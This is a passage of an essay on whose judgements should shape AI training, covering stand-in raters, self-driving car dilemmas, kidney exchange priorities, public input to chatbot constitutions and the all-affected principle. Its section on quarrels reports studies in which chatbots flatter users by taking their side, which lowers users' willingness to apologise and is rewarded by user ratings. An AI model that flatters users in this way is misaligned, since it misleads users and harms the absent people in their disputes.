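κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two groups each call half the comments offensive, they will agree on 50% of the comments by chance, and a kappa of 0.38 means they agree on 69%.

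The paper reports how well each group's predictions matched the other group's real answers, and how well the two groups' own reactions matched each other. The difference shows how much closer raters came to the other group's answers by trying to predict them. The figures below are for 1,110 comments on general political topics.

| Whose view | Who predicted it | Match with the predictors' own reactions | Match with their predictions |
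|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Both columns average about 0.39, so asking people to imagine the other group's reaction worked no better than asking for their own and assuming the other group shared it. If this holds more widely, telling a rater to "think of the pedestrian" will change her answers less than a developer might hope, or will improve some and worsen others.

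On abortion, raters seem to have matched another group's reactions less well when they tried to predict them than when they gave their own. Independents' own reactions to 600 comments on the subject agreed fairly well with Republicans' reactions (kappa 0.36), but Independents' predictions of Republicans' reactions agreed less (0.15). Republicans and Independents also seem to have shared a mistaken view of Democrats. They agreed closely about which of these comments would offend Democrats (0.57), but their predictions matched Democrats' actual reactions no better than chance (−0.05 for Republicans and 0.00 for Independents).

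Developers often treat agreement among raters as a sign of quality, but it can mislead them when raters are predicting another group's reactions. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) reports that, on every measure of agreement within a group, Republicans agreed with one another more when they predicted another group's reactions than when they gave their own. Raters can share a stereotype of another group even when their own reactions differ.

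The scores near zero need some caution, though. On 600 comments about guns, every comparison between groups had a kappa between −0.05 and 0.10. Poor prediction can't fully explain this, because the low scores include the comparison of Democrats' and Independents' own reactions, which involved no prediction and had a kappa of 0.43 on general topics. Panels of six or seven people may have been too small to give steady verdicts. Kappa can also be low when nearly all the comments get the same label. If two groups each independently called 95% of comments offensive, they would agree 90.5% of the time and still have a kappa of 0. Comparing two panels from the same party would have helped to separate these explanations. The results for general topics are more reliable, and show moderate success at best.

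### Changing places in traffic

People's views on self-driving cars also depend on where they imagine themselves. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) surveyed Americans about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people on the road. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants were much less keen to buy such a car, especially when they thought of family members riding in it. They also disapproved of laws that would require cars to behave this way. Their median stated likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with one.

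The reluctance may come more from concern for family than from self-preservation. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), a review of the surveys, reports that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the self-sacrificing car. If so, a rater who accepts a risk for herself may not accept it for a child riding with her.

These answers are compatible, because a person can think that a car ought to save the greater number and still not want to buy one that might kill her children. But a developer who asked only the moral question would build a different car from one who asked only what people would buy. Differences in who was recruited can't explain this, since the same people approved of the car and declined to buy it. The students who wanted to ride in a car that drove more defensively than they did showed a milder version of the same shift.

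Pedestrians have a third position, besides those of citizens and buyers. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers in Dilemma Situations From Different Perspectives*, Noa Kallioinen and colleagues (2019) showed people crash dilemmas from several viewpoints, including a pedestrian's. People who saw the scene as a pedestrian preferred the car to endanger its occupants instead of them, but they didn't show the same preference for saving themselves when the alternative was to endanger other pedestrians. The viewpoint affected people's judgements only in some situations, and affected them less when the car drove itself than when a human drove.

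So the shift consistently favours protecting whichever position the person occupies, but it has limits. It also comes from imagined crashes, and *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns that surveys of this kind may not capture the real situation. Someone who watches a simulated crash from the pavement takes a pedestrian's position for a few minutes, and may know no more than any other rater about walking along that road every day. None of these experiments tested whether passengers can predict what pedestrians would say. They show that the two positions lead to different answers, so a passenger standing in for pedestrians would need to predict their answers.

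### The other person in a quarrel

People often ask chatbots for advice about a quarrel with a partner, friend or colleague. The user can rate the advice, but the other person usually never sees it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how flattering advice affects users. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third.

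In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels described on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where readers had judged the person posting to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set either to support them or to disapprove of what they had done. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after supportive replies than after critical ones.

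| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, replies in two styles | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply from a "human" or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the imagined quarrels, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. But participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, so a developer who trained a chatbot on those ratings would push it towards replies that made an apology less likely.

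The replies may explain some of this. Supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. So a user who might have been able to guess what her friend felt got less help doing so, and then gave a higher rating to the reply that left her friend out.

In this case, outsiders may be better judges than one of the people involved. The forum's readers had only the writer's version of events, but they had no stake in the quarrels and could find fault with the writer. They sided with the absent person in every post of this kind that the researchers collected. When the researchers gave 2,000 of these posts to 11 AI models, the models said on average that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

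The researchers didn't ask the friends and partners whether they wanted an apology or thought they deserved one. The forum's verdict partly makes up for this in the imagined quarrels. For the real ones, the researchers had only the participants' accounts, and some participants may have been right to stand their ground. It is therefore reasonable to infer harm to the other person from the drop in willingness to repair, but the experiments didn't measure that harm.

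Cheng and colleagues compared support with criticism and included no neutral reply, having found that people often read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the gap could therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot as the comparison, in an experiment with 1,099 people reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used a flattering chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The two results are compatible, since blaming someone isn't the same as refusing to apologise to them. But they suggest that flattery may do less to turn people against each other than the *Science* figures imply.

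The comparison with criticism still matters for training, because raters choose between the replies in front of them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. The thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI rewarded before it withdrew its GPT-4o update also came from people judging a chatbot they were using.

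Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants who discussed personal matters with the flattering chatbot were a little less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The study again didn't include participants' friends and relatives, so it doesn't show whether they noticed any change.

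### What medicine has measured

When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. To test how accurate relatives are, researchers ask patients who can still speak for themselves about hypothetical treatments, and separately ask their relatives to predict the answers. David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 of these studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) and found that relatives were right 68% of the time. Relatives whom the patient had chosen for the role, or who had discussed the patient's wishes with them beforehand, were no more accurate.

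As in the political study, people seem to base their predictions on their own preferences. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, found that relatives' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patients'. This works when relative and patient want the same thing, which may explain why relatives are right two-thirds of the time.

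Outsiders also misjudge what it is like to be ill. Health economists ask people to value states of health on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health. David Sackett and George Torrance reported in *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public* (1978) that the public valued life on dialysis at 0.39, while patients on dialysis valued it at 0.56. Later studies also found that patients gave higher values than the public for many chronic conditions, though not for all.

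Outsiders underestimated the harm of ableist comments but appear to overestimate the harm of dialysis, so a developer can't assume that they always underrate what affected people go through. Healthy people may picture the shock of the diagnosis and forget that patients develop routines and find other things to enjoy. Patients may also rate their lives too highly because they have learned to expect less. The gap doesn't show which group is right, and health economists still disagree about whose values should guide public spending.

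The comparison with AI raters is imperfect. A relative has often known the patient for decades and usually wants what is best for them, while a rater has never met the pedestrian and may identify with the passenger, so 68% looks like a generous estimate of what raters could achieve. But the medical questions are also unusually hard, and many questions about driving are easier. Patients waver over whether they would want a ventilator, which makes their answers harder to predict, as with the kidney choices.

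The reasons for using a stand-in also differ. Doctors turn to relatives because the patient can't answer and the decision can't wait. Most pedestrians can answer, and a developer training a self-driving car has months to ask them.

### When outsiders are likely to be right

Outsiders seem to do best when everything that matters is visible. In Goyal and colleagues' study, the control pool's profanity ratings differed sharply from those of each other pool on only 0.8% of comments, compared with 12% for toxicity. This is partly because profanity was rare and rated on a shorter scale, but raters can also see whether a comment contains a swear word. In Phutane and colleagues' study, language models rated openly hostile comments about as toxic as disabled people did, but rated veiled ones as less toxic than disabled people did. In traffic, the equivalents of swearing and open hostility would be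 collisions and running a red light. It is reasonable to expect raters to judge these as pedestrians would, but this is an inference from studies of text, since none of them showed the same driving clips to both groups.

There is fairly good evidence that outsiders judging ableist remarks miss harms known mainly from experience, and their errors ran consistently in one direction. Applying this finding to roads is again an inference. Raters could easily overlook that a blind pedestrian may find a quiet car alarming at a distance that looks ample on a screen, or that a wheelchair user may know she can't get onto the kerb in time. The dialysis figures are a reason to ask the people affected rather than guess the size of the error, or even its direction.

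The car-buying surveys show that conflicts of interest change what people want, but it is less certain that they also stop people from predicting what others want. A passenger may know that the pedestrian would like more room and still choose the close pass, because she was asked which clip she preferred. In that case, asking her to predict the pedestrian's answer could help. The political study gives little reason to expect a large improvement, but Democrats and Republicans may be an unusually hard case, since few people move back and forth between the parties. Nearly every passenger is also a pedestrian at times, and she can use that experience to judge how close is too close for someone like herself, though not for someone who is blind or uses a wheelchair.

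## Methods that ask affected people themselves

A developer who asks affected people directly doesn't have to guess their answers, but someone still has to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how much each answer counts. A system that matches kidney donors with patients and another that sends surplus food to charities show how much these decisions matter. Both learned their priorities from people's choices between two possible recipients, but the kidney system used choices made by crowd workers, while the food system used choices made by people who took part in the service.

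### Crowd workers' priorities for kidney patients

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing but incompatible donor. In a kidney exchange, two such patients swap donors so that each receives a compatible kidney. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. When several sets tie, it needs another way to choose. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used people's moral judgements to break the ties.

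The researchers first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to name four facts about a patient that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. They kept the three most popular: age, health problems linked to behaviour, and general health. Whether a patient had dependants came fourth and was left out. Age had an advantage because the instructions gave it as an example.

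Another 289 workers then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These eight kinds of patient made 28 possible pairs, and every worker judged them all. They took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per choice.

The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24. In this version of the model, the chance of choosing the first patient is 1 / (1 + 0.24), or 81%. Freedman and colleagues point out that the scores don't mean saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second. They used the scores only to break ties, because the workers had never compared different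 numbers of patients, such as two of one kind with three of another. In any one round of matching, the software never arranges fewer transplants to favour a higher-scoring patient.

Even this limited use of the scores had a large effect on which patients found a match. In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores, but with them the highest-ranked patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Most of the change affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), so only the order mattered much.

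The researchers don't recommend using these priorities in a real exchange. They say patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should help set the priorities, and whoever sets them should be able to get expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. More sessions with the same workers would help with a different problem, which is that people often change their answers when the choice of who gets a kidney is close.

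### A food charity where the participants' models vote

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops and caterers can't use. Volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff used to choose a recipient for each donation by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with the charity for a year to build software that would recommend recipients (*WeBuildAI*, 2019).

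The study had 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Each participant was first shown 40 to 50 random pairs of recipient organisations and chose one from each pair. The organisations differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation. Software estimated a set of weights for each participant from these choices. Participants could then write their own scoring rules, and 13 of them later made 50 to 100 more comparisons to retrain their models.

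Fifteen participants completed the whole process. Each had two models, one trained on their comparisons and one built from their written rules. They saw where the models disagreed with each other and with their own answers, then picked the one that represented them better. Ten chose the trained model and five chose the written rules. For each donation, all 23 models rank the eligible organisations, and the software combines the rankings by Borda count. A member of staff sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final choice.

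The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. All but one wanted the weights to differ by role, and the researchers averaged the participants' proposals.

| Group | Participants | Group's share of the vote | Share per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Food donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

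Each member of staff had about five times as much voting power as each recipient organisation. Participants gave staff the most weight because staff ran the service and knew it best. That is a sensible reason to trust their judgement, but it isn't obviously a reason to give less weight to people who need the food.

The researchers tested the system on 1,760 past donations. The typical organisation would have received four donations instead of two, and the median trip would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. On a scale where 0 means that every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one gets them all, inequality would have fallen from 68 to 42. Choosing eligible organisations at random would have lowered it to 32, so spreading food more evenly didn't require anyone's considered views. The poverty rates in the areas receiving food are better evidence that the participants'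 priorities mattered. The median rate would have risen from 18.3% to 21.6%, whereas the staff's own choices had roughly followed the mix of areas on the charity's list.

These figures come from a simulation, and the researchers had not yet deployed the system. They don't show whether volunteers would have agreed to make the trips.

Asking people also corrected staff's assumption that volunteers would put short journeys first. *WeBuildAI* found that volunteers' priorities varied, and some cared as much about recipients' needs. One member of staff wondered whether she had mostly been hearing from volunteers who complained.

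The way the researchers asked still affected the answers. Another member of staff gave more weight to income and poverty when she wrote rules, but more to travel time when she compared organisations, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons because she found it more practical.

The people who eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and earlier interviews suggested that they usually didn't know where the food came from. Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for these people and planned to include the people themselves later. The staff know their clients far better than a crowd worker would, but they are still outsiders speaking for the people with the most at stake.

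### Choosing a jury from recorded raters

Both allocation systems needed new answers from people. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) wanted to change whose views count without collecting new ratings each time. They used a dataset in which 17,280 people had scored the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments from 0 to 4, with five scores per comment. Their model predicts the score each of these people would give a comment, rather than a single score for the comment. It learns from the comment's wording, the groups each person belongs to and the person's other scores.

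Someone running a website then specifies how many seats on a jury of, for example, 12 people should go to each group. The software picks matching raters at random, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with many other juries of the same makeup and reports the median result.

In an invented example, raters from the group that a comment targets would score it 2, while everyone else would score it 0.5. An average above 1 counts as toxic. With three seats for the targeted group, the average is

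(3 × 2 + 9 × 0.5) / 12 = 0.88,

so the comment stays up. With five seats, the average is 1.13 and the website removes it. The software can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of jurors.

On comments that the model hadn't seen, its predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same score for every rater. For Black raters, the new model's error was 0.65 and the standard model's was 1.12. A version given raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so two people from the same group often disagreed in ways that the model could learn only from their own answers. An error of 0.61 is still large when the cut-off for toxicity is 1, but individual errors partly cancel out in a jury, and the average error for groups of ten raters was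 0.27.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original dataset. Using them changed 14% of the decisions, which shows that those decisions depended on who judged, a choice developers usually make without noticing. The changes don't show that the new decisions were better.

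The jurors never see or discuss the comment, and they haven't agreed to serve. Whoever runs the website also picks the jury. In one of the paper's scenarios, a website owner invites members of her community to try out different juries and agree on one, which would give them some control over the choice. A carmaker could reserve seats for wheelchair users in the same way, but only if enough of them had rated its clips, because the software won't fill seats from a group with too few raters.

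### Public input as written rules

Chatbot developers can also ask the public to help write general rules. Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a list of written principles called a constitution. For each prompt, a model compares two generated replies and picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training then uses these picks as it would use human comparisons.

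In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used this method to train a chatbot on principles from the public. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools didn't allow them to match on race. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

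The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ideas that training couldn't put into practice, which left 275. They then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by

share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree.

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included. A statement with 99% support in A and 60% in B has the same overall support, but it scores 0.59 and is excluded.

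*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that a process like this amounts to majority rule. The scoring formula gives a minority some protection only if it votes differently enough to form its own group. If wheelchair users made up 5% of each group, a rule they all opposed could still score 0.90.

The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution contained 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. About half the concepts appeared in both. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, clear language and adapting to people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two chatbots that differed only in their constitutions.

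The chatbot trained on the public constitution showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's constitution on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness but slightly preferred the Anthropic version for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The public version was also slightly less likely to give the same answers as Americans in political opinion surveys, probably because it more often declined to take sides. People may want a chatbot to be neutral even if they aren't neutral themselves, so this isn't necessarily a failure.

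The raters who compared the chatbots were crowd workers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the people who had helped write the rules liked the result. It also didn't measure how closely either chatbot followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on designing constitutions, notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely models follow individual principles in their constitutions.

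Anthropic chose one principle, on respect for disability rights, to add to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, and credited this research as the source.

### OpenAI's comparison with its own rules

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge chatbot replies to prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Around a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four replies to each and explained the ranking.

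OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems, because the model's earlier training had included data on human preferences, and it may have agreed with people partly for that reason. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec.

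Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content. It deferred some other proposals and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody checked whether the new wording matched what participants had intended.

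OpenAI had reason to make the final decision itself, because participants judged replies to individual prompts, and a reply that seems harmless in one conversation might help someone run a mass persuasion campaign. But keeping that decision makes the participants advisers whose advice the company can decline.

Neither company's exercise measured whether discussion would have changed people's views. A deliberative poll is designed to measure this. Researchers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing material and time to discuss it in small groups, then repeat the survey. *WeBuildAI* gave its participants a simpler chance to reconsider. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided while writing rules that size shouldn't matter, then answered new comparisons to test that view. OpenAI says its method needs more context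 and more time for deliberation.

Anthropic and OpenAI still write the rules for their own models in 2026. *Claude's Constitution* describes Anthropic's intentions for its model. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped with the document. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment. Expert help and public feedback may improve the rules, but neither gives affected people a vote on them.

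### When a model takes the rater's place

As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues, the public can read and debate a constitution of written principles much more easily than thousands of unexplained preference ratings from crowd workers. For example, a pedestrian could object to a written rule that cars may pass within a metre of her, but she couldn't find that rule in a table of ratings.

The disadvantage is that people can agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone would accept "leave pedestrians enough room", including the passenger who wants one metre and the pedestrian who wants two. The model that applies the principle then sets the distance. Lee and colleagues likewise write that people who share high-level principles tend to disagree about the thresholds and trade-offs that algorithms need. This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found so little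 polarisation in their votes. Their study also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

Replacing raters with a model splits their role between the people who write the principles, who decide what to value, and the model, which interprets those values in each case. The model's interpretation comes from its training, which may include earlier raters' answers. Those raters may therefore still influence the result, although nobody asked them about the new cases.

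Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known. Professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models, and a fairly small contract might cost about $500,000. Many new teams avoid that expense by using AI feedback or an existing reward model. In 2026, Coyne still called RLHF the dominant method for aligning language models with human values. Some systems combine human ratings with AI feedback. Both of Huang and colleagues' chatbots, for example, learned helpfulness from human ratings and harmlessness from a constitution.

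### Practical objections

Cost is the most common reason for not asking affected people. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes developers who want affected people to take part but use human stand-ins or software instead because of practical constraints. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) notes that some researchers use language models to generate answers in place of real users.

Paying participants is often inexpensive. Freedman and colleagues paid their workers about $374 in total. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour, so someone who attended all four main sessions earned about $45. The larger expense was a year of researchers' work. Lee and colleagues accept that participation isn't always worth the expense, for example when everyone agrees that the only goal is to shorten journeys.

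Self-selection is harder to solve. The food charity recruited by email, and all but one of the participants were white. Lee and colleagues reply that elections and public meetings also depend on volunteers, and they planned to recruit more people from minorities. Huang and colleagues used a representative sample but excluded people who weren't familiar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed that this wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But chatbots may also affect the large minority who hadn't, for example when an employer or a relative uses one.

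Participants also get tired or busy. Eight of the 23 in the food project left before the end, mostly because their schedules or jobs had changed. Models reduce the burden because participants don't have to vote on every donation. But the project kept using the models of those eight people to cast votes, based on their first answers. Lee and colleagues proposed letting people update their models at any time, which would help only those who came back.

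People might also answer strategically. Lee and colleagues consider this unlikely to work, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations and its owner can't foresee the results. That is convincing for a single donation but less so over a year, because a pantry in a very poor area could exaggerate the importance of poverty and expect to gain on average. With 3% of the vote, it couldn't gain much alone, but several similar pantries might together. The researchers say this needs testing in real use.

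People whom nobody can identify in advance are the hardest to include. A carmaker can't know who will be crossing the road next year. Gordon and colleagues suggest a partial answer in changing the jury to suit the case, for example by giving women more seats when a comment concerns women. A car that detected a wheelchair user could likewise give more weight to what wheelchair users had said about being passed by cars. The carmaker would have to ask some wheelchair users beforehand, and the one on the road might not share their views.

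## Whether an accurate prediction would be enough

A carmaker that can't identify the pedestrians its cars will encounter next year could ask raters to predict what they would say. Even if the raters always correctly reported what each passenger, cyclist and pedestrian would judge on reflection, the carmaker would still have to decide what to do when those judgements conflict, and it would not have asked the people affected. How much that matters depends on what the carmaker uses the raters' answers for.

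### Three roles for a rater

Coyne describes three roles that developers give raters, often without saying which. In the role he calls extension, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers don't have time to judge, and the designers can overrule any answer they dislike. Raters who provide evidence tell the designers something new, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. Raters with authority settle the question. Their answer, like the result of a vote, gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is wrong.

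A perfect prediction would do everything that evidence can do. It wouldn't supply authority, which depends on who gives the answer.

Each role calls for a different way of choosing, instructing, checking and combining raters. The questions below adapt Coyne's examples to driving.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which clip fits our driving policy?" | Compare them with the designers' answers | Majority, treating disagreement as noise |
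| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, which pass is safer?" | Look for agreement among raters | Usually majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of its views | "Which would most pedestrians prefer?" | Don't test for agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "How should cars pass people here?" | Don't test for agreement | By whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority |

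A single rater has no authority over anyone. Coyne suggests that a group of raters could gain authority, as a kind of small legislature, if it represents the public and the developer agrees to follow its decisions.

A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with its own answers removes the independence that could have given their verdict any authority. In a hypothetical screening test, candidates judge 20 pairs of clips. They all agree with the developer on ten pairs. On the other ten, half the candidates always side with the developer and half never do. The dissenters match the developer's answers only 50% of the time, so a cut-off of 75% removes all of them. The data then look cleaner because agreement between two randomly chosen raters rises from 75% to 100%.

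Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because raters can't follow both the designers' opinion and an independent standard where the two differ. Coyne allows an exception when the designers want to track something other than their own opinion, such as what frightens pedestrians. They should then choose raters who know about pedestrians, even if those raters disagree with them. Evidence and authority fit together more easily, as in the example of a jury, which Coyne takes from the philosopher David Estlund. A jury's verdict binds people partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because jurors are chosen at random.

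Vague instructions can mix the roles by accident. If raters are asked only whether a pass is "acceptable", one may think of company policy, another of the law, and another of how she wants cars to drive. Coyne suspects this explains some of the low agreement among raters.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked of their raters

Ouyang and colleagues were unusually open about whose views InstructGPT learned. They said they were aligning it to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases. They also screened candidate raters by comparing their rankings and flags for sensitive text with the researchers' own, using a cut-off of roughly 75% agreement on each.

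The raters applied priorities set by the researchers. When producing training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. In the evaluation guide, the researchers told raters to decide borderline cases by considering which reply they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. This test puts the rater in the user's place. If a landlord asks for a letter to a tenant, the test gives the rater no reason to read the letter as the tenant would.

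Most of this fits extension. Coyne objects that the researchers also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, and so treated the candidates as sources of evidence. His exception could cover this, since the researchers may have wanted to defer to people who knew more. But the researchers marked the sensitive-speech test against their own labels, so a candidate who recognised a slur they had missed would have lost marks.

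At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues largely let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and didn't filter the workers by agreement. They reviewed the roughly 20 workers who had produced the most data, about 80% of the total, and selected people mainly for how varied and sophisticated their conversations with the chatbot were. Coyne classes this as evidence, because the team was looking for good judgement and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

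Bai and colleagues only conjectured that people who write well are better judges of harm. They also say that users will prefer the trained model at a predictable rate if the crowd workers represent them well, but choosing workers for their writing gives little reason to expect them to be representative. Coyne criticises the team for discussing hard cases with raters on a Slack channel, which would have mixed the researchers' views into the ratings. This criticism seems weak, because the team's paper describes the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems.

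In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI gave their contractors about 100 example comparisons to follow. They warned that approval from the same contractors who had trained the model would show that it had fitted their ratings, but not that those ratings captured what the researchers "really care about".

### Responsibility without authority

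A developer has some excuse for deferring to raters who are experts or representatives of the public, but not if it wrote the scoring rules, dismissed raters who disagreed and kept a veto over the result. A carmaker that did this might still answer a frightened pedestrian's complaint by saying that thousands of people taught the car to drive. Coyne compares this to what the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call agency laundering. Responsibility appears to pass to the raters, although the developer has kept most of the control.

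Ouyang and colleagues avoid this by saying they don't claim that the researchers, the raters or OpenAI's customers are the right source of preferences, and by including the wider population among those with a stake. This keeps responsibility with OpenAI but doesn't give the wider population more influence.

If a developer would ask again or set aside a verdict it disliked, its raters are advisers and don't have authority over the decision. That arrangement can be reasonable, and Coyne sees an advantage in keeping developers clearly responsible for harm.

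He recommends separating the questions that raters answer and choosing a role for each. Evidence on whether a car can stop in time should come from engineers, and evidence on whether a one-metre pass frightens pedestrians should come from pedestrians. A survey can't determine how much delay passengers should accept to spare pedestrians that fear, so someone needs the authority to decide it.

### Who is entitled to a say

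The idea that affected people should have that authority is old. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces it to a maxim of Roman law that everyone must approve what touches everyone. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, give a modern version, which is that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it.

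The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended the principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A democracy can't settle who may vote by holding a vote, because it would first have to know whose votes to count. Countries mostly decide this by where people live. Goodin argues that this made sense because neighbours' interests tend to depend on one another, which suggests that the interests are what matter. In *Proximity Principle Adieu*, he adds that living nearby is no longer a very good guide to whose interests are connected.

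Goodin also found a circularity in the obvious version of the principle. In an invented example, a carmaker must send its cars down either Elm Street or Oak Street, and it wants to consult only the people its decision actually affects. If it chooses Elm Street, only the residents there should have had a vote, and they would have chosen Oak Street. If it chooses Oak Street, the reverse happens. Goodin concludes that everyone any possible option might affect should have a say.

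For a national parliament, that could include most of the world. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) accepts that objections about workability are compelling in their own terms, but treats the principle as a guide to how far democracy should reach, not as a plan for organising states. A carmaker's problem is more manageable because it is choosing how its cars pass people on particular roads.

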